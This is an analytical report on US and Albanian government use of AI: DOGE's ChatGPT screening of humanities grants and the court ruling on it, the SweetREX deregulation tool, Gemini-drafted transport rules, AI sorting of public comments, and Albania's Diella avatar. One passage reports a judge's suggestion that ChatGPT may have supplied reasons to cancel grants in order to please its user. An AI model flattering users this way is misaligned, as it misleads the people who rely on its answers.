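Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated not applicable. He submitted each grant's description to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications, so the assessment depended entirely on short summaries in a spreadsheet.

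The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection to DEI could count as a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of surviving Roman laws because it would contribute to the understanding of Roman history. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for recordings of Boston Pops concerts, which it described as "valuable cultural heritage". For a study of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes, it answered yes with an explanation that summarised the project and added only "#DEI".

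McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to please its user. That is possible, but she had no direct evidence for it. The wording of the question explains much of ChatGPT's output, since almost any project about people or culture relates to inclusion in some way.

ChatGPT did answer no for some projects. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, explaining that the series would recognise their contributions, but no for a programme in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would read literature about war, explaining that it "focuses on veterans". The main difference between the two explanations was the ethnicity of the veterans in the first project, a distinction that later became important in court.

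Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff's ratings and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that the explanations came from ChatGPT, and he later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully checked the explanations. Fox could have rejected any answer, but the government couldn't name any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

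### Who cancelled the grants?

McDonald objected to some of the cancellations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for ending a grant if the explanation on the spreadsheet showed no connection with DEI, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, as Cavanaugh later said under oath.

DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed in McDonald's signature with his permission, and sent them from an email account outside the endowment. One of the endowment's directors told recipients that this "was not an agency decision". The version of the letter that McMahon reproduces cites the president's agenda and the need to cut spending but doesn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, so recipients could not have learned from it how the government had chosen which grants to cancel.

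McDonald therefore had formal authority over the grants, while Fox and Cavanaugh had effective control. It is less clear how much control had passed to ChatGPT. Cavanaugh testified that nothing related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that the government cancelled because it identified them as related to DEI.

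DOGE also cancelled several hundred grants that it had not marked as DEI. It spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. McDonald understood that the aim was to start with a clean slate. A much more accurate model would have produced better explanations, but it would probably have saved few of the grants.

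ChatGPT mainly helped by letting two people produce more than a thousand written reasons without help from anyone who knew the subject. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally worked fast so that government employees could not delay cancellations. The endowment's staff had rated these grants as unrelated to DEI, but DOGE was able to bypass the staff. This is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, that AI could free leaders from depending on officials who might refuse to cooperate.

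It's a weak example, though, because DOGE could have done much the same without AI. Fox's keyword search didn't need a language model, and he could have cancelled every grant from the Biden years without writing a separate reason for each. The decisive step was the acting chair giving way to two people who had no legal power over him.

### What the court decided

The court almost did not learn that ChatGPT had been used. The government's first record of the decision contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI or keyword searches. In December 2025, McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, and it handed over about 3,700 more documents. The additional evidence changed her view of the case. Before seeing it, she had found in 2025 that the recipients were unlikely to prove that DOGE had acted without legal authority. On 7 May 2026, she ruled for them on that claim and on their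 free speech and equal protection claims.

McMahon held that Congress had given the chair limited power to award and end these grants, and had given DOGE no power over them. The president's orders didn't support the government's case, because they only asked DOGE to advise. In an earlier dispute over public access to DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was purely advisory. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. McMahon concluded that McDonald's signature was "a fig leaf" for a decision DOGE had made.

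The free speech ruling would apply even if McDonald had made every decision himself. The endowment pays for private people to express their own ideas, so under the First Amendment the government may not withdraw a grant because it dislikes those ideas. McMahon found that the government had done this to projects it associated with DEI, and had also unlawfully punished recipients for a supposed association with the Biden administration. She accepted that, in general, the government has no duty to subsidise every kind of speech, as it had argued, and that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had specifically told the endowment to support work on minority and tribal cultures, and DOGE had treated such work as a reason to cancel grants. ChatGPT had mislabelled many of the projects, but this did not change the ruling, because the government had still cancelled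 them for the ideas it thought they expressed.

On equal protection, McMahon found that DOGE had used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. She pointed to Fox's search terms and to hundreds of ChatGPT's explanations. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans after the Civil War. Fox testified that the film counted as DEI because "it's focused on a singular race". The government said that the cancellations rewarded merit and reduced waste, but nobody at DOGE had compared projects on merit. McMahon cited the two programmes for veterans as an example, because nothing about cost or quality explained why DOGE had flagged only one of them. This part of the ruling may be the easiest to challenge, because the characteristics were often those of the people a project was about, not those of the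 grant holder.

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made the classifications the government's own for constitutional purposes. She compared the government to a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and then blames AI for them.

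McMahon did not hold that using AI was unlawful in itself. The cancellations would have been illegal on the same grounds if Fox had written all the explanations by hand. The ruling would not forbid the chair of the endowment from using a model to find recipients who had failed to submit their financial reports and then having staff check each case.

The recipients also claimed that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", which is the usual test in American law of whether an agency considered the relevant facts and gave a sensible explanation. McMahon did not decide this claim, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and the recipients had already won on other grounds. Of all their claims, this one was the most likely to produce a rule about AI, because a court deciding it would have to consider whether an agency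 can rely on a model's unchecked, one-line answer based on a summary.

### Whether the grants came back

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and forbade it to redirect the money on the basis of the cancellations, but she did not require immediate payment. Recipients who want a court to award them the money may have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. By the end of June 2026, almost 15 months after DOGE cancelled the grants, the endowment had offered to reinstate them, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026).

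The ruling did not restore the agency itself. In 2025, McMahon had dismissed the parts of the lawsuit that concerned closed programmes and staff cuts at the endowment. According to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), ACLS and its fellow plaintiffs took the closures to a higher court, with a hearing set for 29 May 2026. The government can reinstate an old grant by sending a letter, but it needs experienced staff to assess new applications as the endowment used to.

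Reinstatement came too late for some recipients to use their grants as planned. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches English at Pennsylvania State University, had won $60,000 to write a book about a 1962 temple theft and the international trade in antiquities. According to her complaint, the endowment required her to take a year's leave from her job. Her grant was due to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and McMahon's ruling came a week after it would have ended.

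## Has AI changed which US federal rules are repealed or written?

DOGE could end a grant by sending a letter, but to end a regulation, a federal agency normally has to repeat the public procedure used to create it and defend its reasons in court if anyone sues. In July 2025, the Washington Post reported that DOGE planned to use AI to get rid of half of all federal regulations by January 2026. That month, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation was preparing to draft new rules with Gemini, Google's language model. Both plans were based on the assumption that rulemaking is mostly reading and writing, which a language model can do in minutes.

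### How an agency makes or repeals a rule

The procedure comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). Aida describes the main steps in *Ticking the Boxes*. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, and anyone may comment. It then publishes the final rule with answers to all significant comments. The preamble to each document gives the agency's evidence and reasons, and is often much longer than the binding text. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important drafts before publication.

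An agency can shorten the usual rulemaking process by issuing a direct final rule if it expects no serious objection, for example when it removes an obsolete provision. In urgent cases it can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication, and collect comments afterwards.

A court will set aside a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", a test that McMahon did not need to apply to the humanities grants. Ascher and Lewis explain in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The Supreme Court set out these grounds in 1983, in a case about a repeal. The Department of Transportation had withdrawn a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Court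 ruled against it because it had not considered requiring only airbags. An agency therefore has to give good reasons for repealing a rule, though it rarely has to explain keeping one.

### Inside SweetREX

DOGE's deregulation tool, SweetREX, was named after Christopher Sweet, the DOGE associate who created it while a third-year economics student. It ran mainly on Gemini. DOGE introduced it at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), and the legal organisation Democracy Forward later obtained the slides and instructions through freedom of information requests. The reviewer guide, released as HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describes the process.

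For each section of a regulation, the program collected the statutes the regulation cites as its legal authority. It gave these to the model with more than 8,000 words of instructions, parts of which the government withheld. The model produced a spreadsheet with one row per section, giving a yes or no answer to whether a statute required the section, with an explanation. The reviewer then chose "agree", "disagree" or "exclude". "Exclude" was for special cases, such as a section the department was already changing in a separate procedure.

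| The model's finding | If the reviewer agrees | If the reviewer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| A statute requires the section | The section stays, and the reviewer checks for clauses to remove | The section goes, with about one sentence of explanation |
| No statute requires the section | The section goes, and the reviewer need not explain | The section stays, with three or four sentences of explanation |

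Even when a section stayed, the model could mark parts of it for deletion. In one example from the guide, the model had put brackets around a clause in a sugar regulation that fines companies for knowingly selling more than their allotted amount. To save such a clause, a reviewer had to enter its number or text in another cell and again write three or four sentences about why it was essential.

The program ignored any changes reviewers made outside the yellow cells. It used their explanations when it drafted the legal documents. The spreadsheet also had cells for recording that policy staff and lawyers had finished their reviews, but according to the guide, the AI application does not refer to them. These cells helped the department track the reviews, but did not stop the program from drafting a repeal that no lawyer had approved.

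After the review, a lawyer uploaded the spreadsheet and received a marked-up copy of the regulation, a proposed rule and a direct final rule. DOGE supplied both rules because the second took hardly any extra effort. Lawyers were to edit these drafts before sending them to OIRA. Once the public had commented, the program would group the comments by argument, and staff would select the arguments they wanted in the final rule. The program would then email them a draft within minutes.

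### Deletion as the default

The instructions to reviewers included a sentence describing the proposed eliminations as "the default case". The same sentence was already in the instructions Langmack sent HUD colleagues early in the process, in late May and early June, with spreadsheets for about ten parts of the department (Langmack 2025).

DOGE's slides promised that agency staff would make all the decisions. Staff could keep any section by writing three sentences to justify it, which is not much work for an expert who knows that a rule matters. Across hundreds of rows, however, it was easiest to agree with every deletion. DOGE's process also reversed the burden that courts impose, since reviewers had to justify keeping a rule while the model generated the reasons for removing it.

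Within the spreadsheet, SweetREX therefore worked much like a level-three system, whose answer stands unless an official objects. The overall process was closer to level two, because nothing took legal effect until lawyers had edited the drafts and the agency had published them.

The question in the first column also made deletion more likely, because a statute can allow a rule without requiring it. If Congress tells a department to make sure subsidised homes are safe, for example, the department may lawfully require handrails on the stairs, even though no statute mentions them. The guide let reviewers keep such a rule if it was necessary for another reason, but they had to override the model to do so.

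The model also had to apply nine criteria, which DOGE said it had derived from a presidential order and from *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that judges should not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Some criteria were legal, such as whether a rule had a clear basis in the best reading of the statute. Three required policy judgments, including whether a rule's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh its public benefits. According to the slides, the model received the text of the regulation and the related statutes, which contain little information about what a rule costs or whom it protects. The VA's contract program had a similar flaw in its question about prices.

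A HUD employee told the Washington Post that the tool had made several errors. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that the tool misread complex language and wrongly indicated that the people who drafted some of the regulations had misunderstood the law. A reviewer who knew the statute could catch that kind of mistake, given enough time.

### How long did each section get?

DOGE planned to screen about 200,000 federal regulations and remove about 100,000 of them. In slides quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, it claimed that HUD had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks. The slides did not show how many of those decisions were deletions. Three HUD employees confirmed that the department had used an AI tool to review hundreds of lines of regulation, and perhaps more than 1,000.

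The number of reviewers is unknown, so the time they spent on each section can only be roughly estimated. One full-time reviewer would have 80 hours over two working weeks, or 4.4 minutes per section. Ten full-time reviewers, roughly one for each part of HUD that received a spreadsheet, would have 44 minutes per section, or 11 minutes if they spent only a quarter of their time on the review. The time would be shorter if a policy specialist and a lawyer each had to read every row.

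Ascher and Lewis report that DOGE allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposed repeal. At that speed, three people could have covered all 1,083 sections in nine days, and 20 people could screen the whole federal code in about a year. Twelve minutes might be enough to confirm that a section refers to a programme that no longer exists, but it is very little time to read several statutes and decide whether the model's analysis of them is correct.

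DOGE also claimed that the tool would save 93 per cent of the labour. In the slides, a lawyer working without AI spends ten hours per section drafting the proposal, ten analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments, and ten drafting the final rule. With AI, these tasks take 30, 12 and 30 minutes. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* gives 36 hours without AI and 2.4 hours with it, which match the 93 per cent, but presents them as the time needed for comments alone.

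Neither side of the comparison is realistic. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that analysing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to finish quickly. A lawyer who spends 12 minutes on 100,000 comments has less than a hundredth of a second for each, and so would be reading only the program's summary. Many rules attract too few comments to need such a tool. One HUD document from May 2026 had received 11 (Federal Register, 2026).

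### What happened to the 100,000 rules?

DOGE wanted to remove half of all regulations by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. The White House never publicly committed to this goal. In July 2025 a spokesperson said that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit", and Ascher and Lewis later noted that the large number of drafts expected had not reached OIRA.

Agencies issued 2,441 regulations of all kinds in 2025, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026). This isn't directly comparable with DOGE's figure of 100,000, because DOGE probably counted sections, and one regulation can repeal many sections. But even if every regulation issued that year had been a repeal, each would have had to remove about 41 sections on average to reach that figure.

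The administration continued to cut rules. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that its plan for 2026 targets 702 rules and projects savings of $1.5 trillion, compared with $211.8 billion the year before. These are intentions and forecasts, since each repeal still has to go through the legal procedure. DOGE had also promised savings of $1.5 trillion in its slides, but that was a yearly figure for removing half of all regulations, and the matching number does not show that the 2026 plan came from the tool.

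SweetREX is hard to link to any particular repeal. In May 2026, a person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that the documents did not show whether the tool had led HUD to write or repeal any rule, and that nobody could tell from the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. HUD's public list of AI systems did not include SweetREX, and the department's press office did not answer questions about whether HUD had used it.

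Some repeals resemble SweetREX's output. In May 2026, HUD removed an extra layer of review for federally backed apartment projects on the grounds that no statute had ever explicitly required it, according to The Real Deal's *HUD trims review for federally backed multifamily projects* (2026). SweetREX would have had its model check for the same thing. But developers had complained about such reviews for years, and the repeal followed a presidential order on energy and permits, so HUD had reasons to act without AI. The best candidates for repeals written with the tool are at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where DOGE claimed in slides that the tool had written "100% of deregulations". Reports of that claim do not identify the rules, and the people who made it were promoting the tool.

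The completed HUD spreadsheets could partly show whether SweetREX affected which rules the department repealed. If HUD later repealed the sections that reviewers had agreed to delete and kept the others, the tool would at least have helped determine which rules were considered for repeal. It made little difference if the repeals came mostly from lists that officials already had.

The administration also sped up rulemaking without AI by skipping the public comment stage, which saves more time than automating it but gives opponents an obvious reason to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) describes how agencies did this repeatedly. In one case, Trump declared in an order that no comments were needed on loosening the limits on water flow from showerheads.

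### Drafting rules with Gemini

The Department of Transportation's plan went beyond repealing rules to drafting them with AI. In December 2025, more than 100 of its employees attended a demonstration of how to draft rules with the department's version of Gemini. ProPublica reconstructed the demonstration and a later meeting of the department's leaders from records and interviews with six employees.

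The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini. It produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, though one employee remembered that the document lacked the text that would have become law. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. According to one employee, he called most of what goes into a preamble "word salad".

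These remarks overlook that a preamble contains the reasons a court examines when somebody challenges the rule. The share of the text that AI writes also does not show how much of the decision it made. If Gemini writes 90 per cent of a document about train brakes, but an engineer chooses the required stopping distance and can defend it, the engineer has decided the main point. If Gemini also suggests the distance and the engineer only corrects the wording, Gemini has largely determined that choice.

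The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. He told colleagues "We want good enough," according to the meeting notes, and said that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes.

Several alarmed employees pointed out that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and earlier court decisions, and that mistakes in transport rules can injure or kill people. One feared that their job would become proofreading for a machine. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to letting a high school intern write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, which made faster drafting more attractive but left fewer people to check the drafts.

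One reasonable argument for the plan is that complex rules can take years to write, and people may be hurt while a safety rule is delayed. Language models have also improved quickly, so a poor demonstration in December 2025 is weak evidence of what a later model can do when given the relevant documents. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher (2026) says models can be good research assistants, for example to summarise the literature or argue against a proposal. But he thinks an agency should generate no more text than its staff have time to evaluate, and should not give a model work that takes as long to check as to do. A lawyer can easily check whether a model has described one court case correctly, but would struggle to check a claim that a rule is consistent with every relevant case.

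Tech Policy Press' *Trump administration official says quiet part out loud on AI-in-government plans* argues that the models would make the decisions. It infers a lot from its evidence, which is partly a remark about people monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions" that another transport official made on a panel about adopting AI in general. Zerzan was talking about how quickly staff could get a draft. Still, a department that accepts "good enough" drafts from a model may unintentionally leave many smaller choices to it.

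ProPublica identified one rule that the Department of Transportation had drafted with AI, according to an employee briefed on the matter. It was a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished in January 2026. This is evidence that the department had begun to carry out its plan, but not that Gemini had changed what any rule in force requires. Two of the administration's top technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

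Other agencies were building similar tools. Ascher notes that the Treasury reported one that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents. Supporters of deregulation see more promise in using AI to find rules than to draft documents. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that AI is well suited to finding duplicate rules and rules that depart from their statutes, so that staff know where to look. It also warns that a court could strike down a final rule full of errors, even minor ones.

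### Using AI to read public comments

Agencies also use AI, with less publicity, to process public comments on proposed rules. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel in July 2026 that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort them by topic, and that software can now do this quickly and rather well (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment.

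Whether commenters support or oppose a proposed rule is of limited legal use. An agency can adopt a rule that most commenters oppose, but it must answer every significant argument. If 50,000 people send the same letter, the agency has one argument to answer, and a single comment from an engineer who has found an error in its calculations may matter more than all the letters. A program that groups similar comments is good at handling the letters but could put the engineer's comment in a broad category where officials miss it.

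Staff might have to read all the comments to find out whether the software missed a significant one, which would cancel the saving from using it. Ascher suggests that agencies run the software on comments from old rules and compare the results with the analysis their staff wrote at the time. For a new rule, staff could pick some comments they consider significant and check whether the software's summary includes them. Either test would give an agency an error rate for the software. Few agencies know the error rate of the contractors who do this work now.

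Some people worry more about deliberate misuse than accidental omissions. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned the July panel that officials could instruct a model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender, much as DOGE had used ChatGPT on the humanities grants. He did not claim that any agency had done this. Officials could always ignore comments, but they needed staff to sort them, and those staff could object or talk to a reporter.

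### Can a rule drafted by AI meet the duty to give reasons?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the law applies only to the reasons an agency publishes or also to how officials reached them. Many of them set out their positions in a series on AI and the Administrative Procedure Act on *Notice & Comment*, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog.

The APA allows an agency to act only after "consideration of the relevant matter presented". Ascher and Lewis, of the legal group Governing for Impact, doubt that officials have considered anything if they merely approve a model's draft. Courts already require agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and know the models' limits. By analogy, an agency would have to explain how it chose and instructed a language model and why it trusts the output. Ascher and Lewis also cite a ruling that an agency may breach its duty if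 it depends on severely skewed summaries of comments. They accept that the legal analysis would differ if people do substantial work on the drafts, as DOGE's former general counsel says they must.

Jones and Ünel's *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* focuses on the published rule. The APA does not prohibit an agency from using software to analyse evidence or even recommend a policy. If the final rule includes a coherent explanation that weighs the evidence and answers the main objections, they expect that a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI. Without such an explanation, the court will strike the rule down regardless of who or what wrote it. They add that rulemaking already fell far short of the ideal of open deliberation, since agencies largely settle their rules before taking public comments and often pay contractors to read them.

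Jones and Ünel probably better predict what courts will do in ordinary cases, because judges are reluctant to investigate how officials think and often will not know that an agency used AI. Ascher and Lewis better explain what the procedure is meant to achieve. Aida describes how the procedure could fail unnoticed. An agency could publish long, polished answers to every comment although nobody there had read even the best comments in full. An employee who has to write a rebuttal may discover that the critic is right, but a model told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" is much less likely to flag the problem.

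Another objection is that nobody can fully explain how a language model reaches its answers. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that a model might rely on a factor the law forbids, such as a stereotype in its training data, without the agency knowing. They want the government to demand information about training when it buys a model, which its usual rules for commercial purchases make difficult. That information would help, but it wouldn't show why the model flagged a particular section. Courts can't see inside an official's mind either, so they judge the reasons and evidence. The objection is therefore strongest when an agency adopts a model's conclusion without reasons of its own.

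Jones and Ünel think a rule would be easier to defend if officials chose from three standards that a model had set out, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, than if they adopted the only standard it proposed. SweetREX's drafts would be vulnerable if reviewers simply agreed with a deletion, since the agency lost the airbag case because it had failed to consider an alternative.

Aida, Jones and Ünel want agencies to disclose when they use AI in rulemaking, and Aida suggests that agencies might also have to publish the prompts. Agencies have a reason to resist, because even Jones and Ünel expect that a judge who already distrusts a rule could turn against it on learning that AI helped write it.

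## Does Albania's AI minister award public contracts?

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI character called Diella as a minister who would take over public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. The system could not yet make these decisions, and by late 2026 there was still no public evidence that Diella or any other AI system had awarded a contract. Rama said that November that work on the necessary software was about to begin and that people would keep making the decisions.

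### A chatbot on a government website

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for most public services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Users see an avatar of a woman in traditional dress and can speak to it.

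By the time Rama promoted it, Diella had issued more than 36,600 digital documents and provided about 1,000 services, according to HODL FM, a small news site. The site also credits Diella with about 95 per cent of services to citizens. That figure probably describes the whole e-Albania portal, since *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the European Movement Albania, gives the same percentage for the portal's digital services.

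Issuing such documents takes little judgment. If a citizen asks for a birth certificate, the register already contains the information, and the software only has to deliver the right document. The German broadcaster DW reported in October 2025 that Diella gave simple answers on the portal. Comparing bids for a road or a hospital is much harder, because somebody has to decide whether a low bid is realistic and how much extra quality is worth. Diella's work on e-Albania therefore gave little indication of how well it would handle tenders.

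### What the decree said

Rama told a meeting of his Socialist Party that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries "into the hands of Diella", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Foreign media reported this as fact. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025), for example, said the bot "will award all public tenders".

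Diella was not, however, on the list of 16 cabinet members that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September 2025, according to DW. A decree instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. The sources agree on this, but AI World quotes the provision as Article 2 of a decree of 12 September, Tirana Times places it in Article 3, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* dates the decree to 19 September.

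The constitution's rules on appointing ministers don't mention AI, as AI World points out, and DW concludes that Diella has no legal existence. The government responded that month with a speech to parliament by the avatar, which said the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Even if that allows an artificial minister, it doesn't give one any powers. The speech also described a more modest role for Diella than Rama had. "I am not here to replace people but to help them," the avatar said, according to Global Finance's *AI Minister Albania*.

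Opposition politicians objected to the prime minister's direct responsibility for Diella, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*. The arrangement concentrates power, but it also makes clear who should answer politically if the system fails. At the US humanities endowment, by contrast, one official's name was on the letters while two other people chose the grants. Legal liability for a mistake in a tender is less clear. Albania changed its procurement law in 2024 to allow some uses of AI, but Brojka found that the changes do not specify which institution is liable when a system goes wrong.

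### The promises and the deadline

Rama promised to use AI in procurement before he made Diella a minister. In 2025 he announced a partnership with Microsoft to build a procurement platform that College of Europe's *The Unexpected AI Unicorn in Europe* describes as fully AI-powered and contactless. According to Tirfax News, he said at a Franco-Albanian event that year that AI would power 95 per cent of the procurement process and that he expected the system to be fully operational by the end of 2026. The platform would remove human contact from nearly every stage.

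It is unclear what the 95 per cent would measure. Software that checked whether each bidder had attached a tax certificate would be used in almost every tender but would affect few of the results. Software that scored bids in 5 per cent of tenders could have far more effect on who got public money.

Rama's September 2025 pledge went further, promising that tenders would be "100% incorruptible" and public funds completely transparent. But by May 2026, the government had not yet bought the system it would need. Brojka concluded from public information and enquiries that AKSHI would procure a separate AI system for tenders rather than use the e-Albania chatbot. She said Rama's announcement bordered on public relations. AKSHI had not answered her questions.

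The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, later gave a less ambitious target. She said the government aimed to include AI in procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. She spoke at the signing of an agreement for UNOPS, a United Nations agency that manages purchases and projects, to help Albania's central purchasing body for six months. The government's announcement is undated, but Rama described UNOPS as assisting that body in November 2026, so the two sides probably signed in 2026. That would make the target autumn 2027, most of a year after Rama's original deadline, and the target is only for AI to be part of the process.

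On 17 November 2026, six weeks before the deadline, Rama presented a new model for centralised purchasing. A specialised body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, will plan and run tenders for ministries and some other institutions. Rama said the government was "ready to begin" building the new electronic procurement system, according to the Media and Information Agency's text of the speech, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Since work on the system had not started by mid-November, it could not be fully operational by the end of December.

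Rama also introduced a second AI character, Gjoni, who he said would appear "soon" and handle a number of procurement processes. Rama did not explain how Gjoni's work would differ from Diella's. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*, he said that losing bidders could go through a tender's record page by page, that nothing on Diella's screen would happen in a closed process, and that the decision would again belong to a person.

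24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* that day described Diella as already overseeing the process, whereas Rama said it would do so in future. Diella's contribution to the event was a video message presenting the new model, according to 24 Orë's *Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

### Which parts of a tender could AI handle?

The 2024 changes to the procurement law permit AI in four areas, according to Brojka. The table compares these areas with the system Rama described in November 2026. Neither column lists what AI had already done.

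| Stage of a tender | What the 2024 changes allow | What Rama planned |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirements | AI can help draft requests for proposals | Diella oversees the technical specifications |
| Setting the maximum price | No mention of AI | Diella oversees the calculation |
| Collecting bidders' paperwork | No mention of AI | Diella retrieves it from more than 40 public registers |
| Examining and scoring bids | AI can support digital auctions and electronic lists of approved suppliers | Diella oversees the methods |
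| Choosing the winner | No mention of AI | A person decides |
| Handling complaints | AI can help pause and restart a tender automatically | Losing bidders can check the record by hand |
| Monitoring the contract | AI can monitor how the supplier carries it out | No specific role |

There is no public evidence that AI had performed any of these steps in a real tender by late 2026. In February, an expert quoted in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) saw no public sign that Diella made decisions autonomously. In August, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) still reported that Diella would "eventually" help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. Officials may have privately used an AI tool to draft a document, but that would not be the system Rama had announced.

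Under Albanian law, the public body making the purchase awards the contract, so officials at ministries and agencies still signed the awards. In this case, the signatures probably indicate that people rather than an AI made the decisions, because the officials had no AI recommendation to adopt.

Rama's plan also became more cautious before anyone had built the system. In September 2025 he described something close to level four, where the system decides alone. The November 2026 version resembles level two, where the system recommends and an official decides. Whether that official had effective control would depend on how closely people examined Diella's assessment of the bids.

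Letting losing bidders check the record, as promised, could help. A company that has lost a large contract has a strong reason to look for mistakes and usually knows the market, unlike an official reviewing many similar files. It would need to see how the system scored each bid, including the winner's, but some of that information may be commercially sensitive. A threatened company may not complain at all.

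### The agency that built Diella

On 16 December 2025, Tirana Times (2025) reported that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had acted against eight people in an investigation of AKSHI. A court placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest, which does not require a conviction, on suspicion that they belonged to a criminal group that manipulated public tenders. Four days later, Tirana Times reported that prosecutors alleged the two had worked with criminal intermediaries and members of law enforcement to control tenders and intimidate people.

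Anliker writes in the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that the suspects allegedly steered contracts to connected companies and used pressure and threats to keep competitors away. Prosecutors also accuse senior AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, IntelliNews reported in August 2026, drawing on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists.

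The allegations remain unproven. The director and deputy had not been formally charged when Koha reported on the case in January 2026, and Rama said that "we have to wait and see". ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open in September 2026, a year after Diella's appointment.

They concern how AKSHI awarded contracts, and do not show that anyone tampered with Diella. But the agency reports directly to Rama and, if Brojka is right, will choose the supplier of the AI system for tenders. An agency under investigation for rigging tenders would then use an ordinary tender to buy the software that is supposed to prevent rigging. Independent experts could reduce this risk by running the purchase or by testing the system before anyone uses it.

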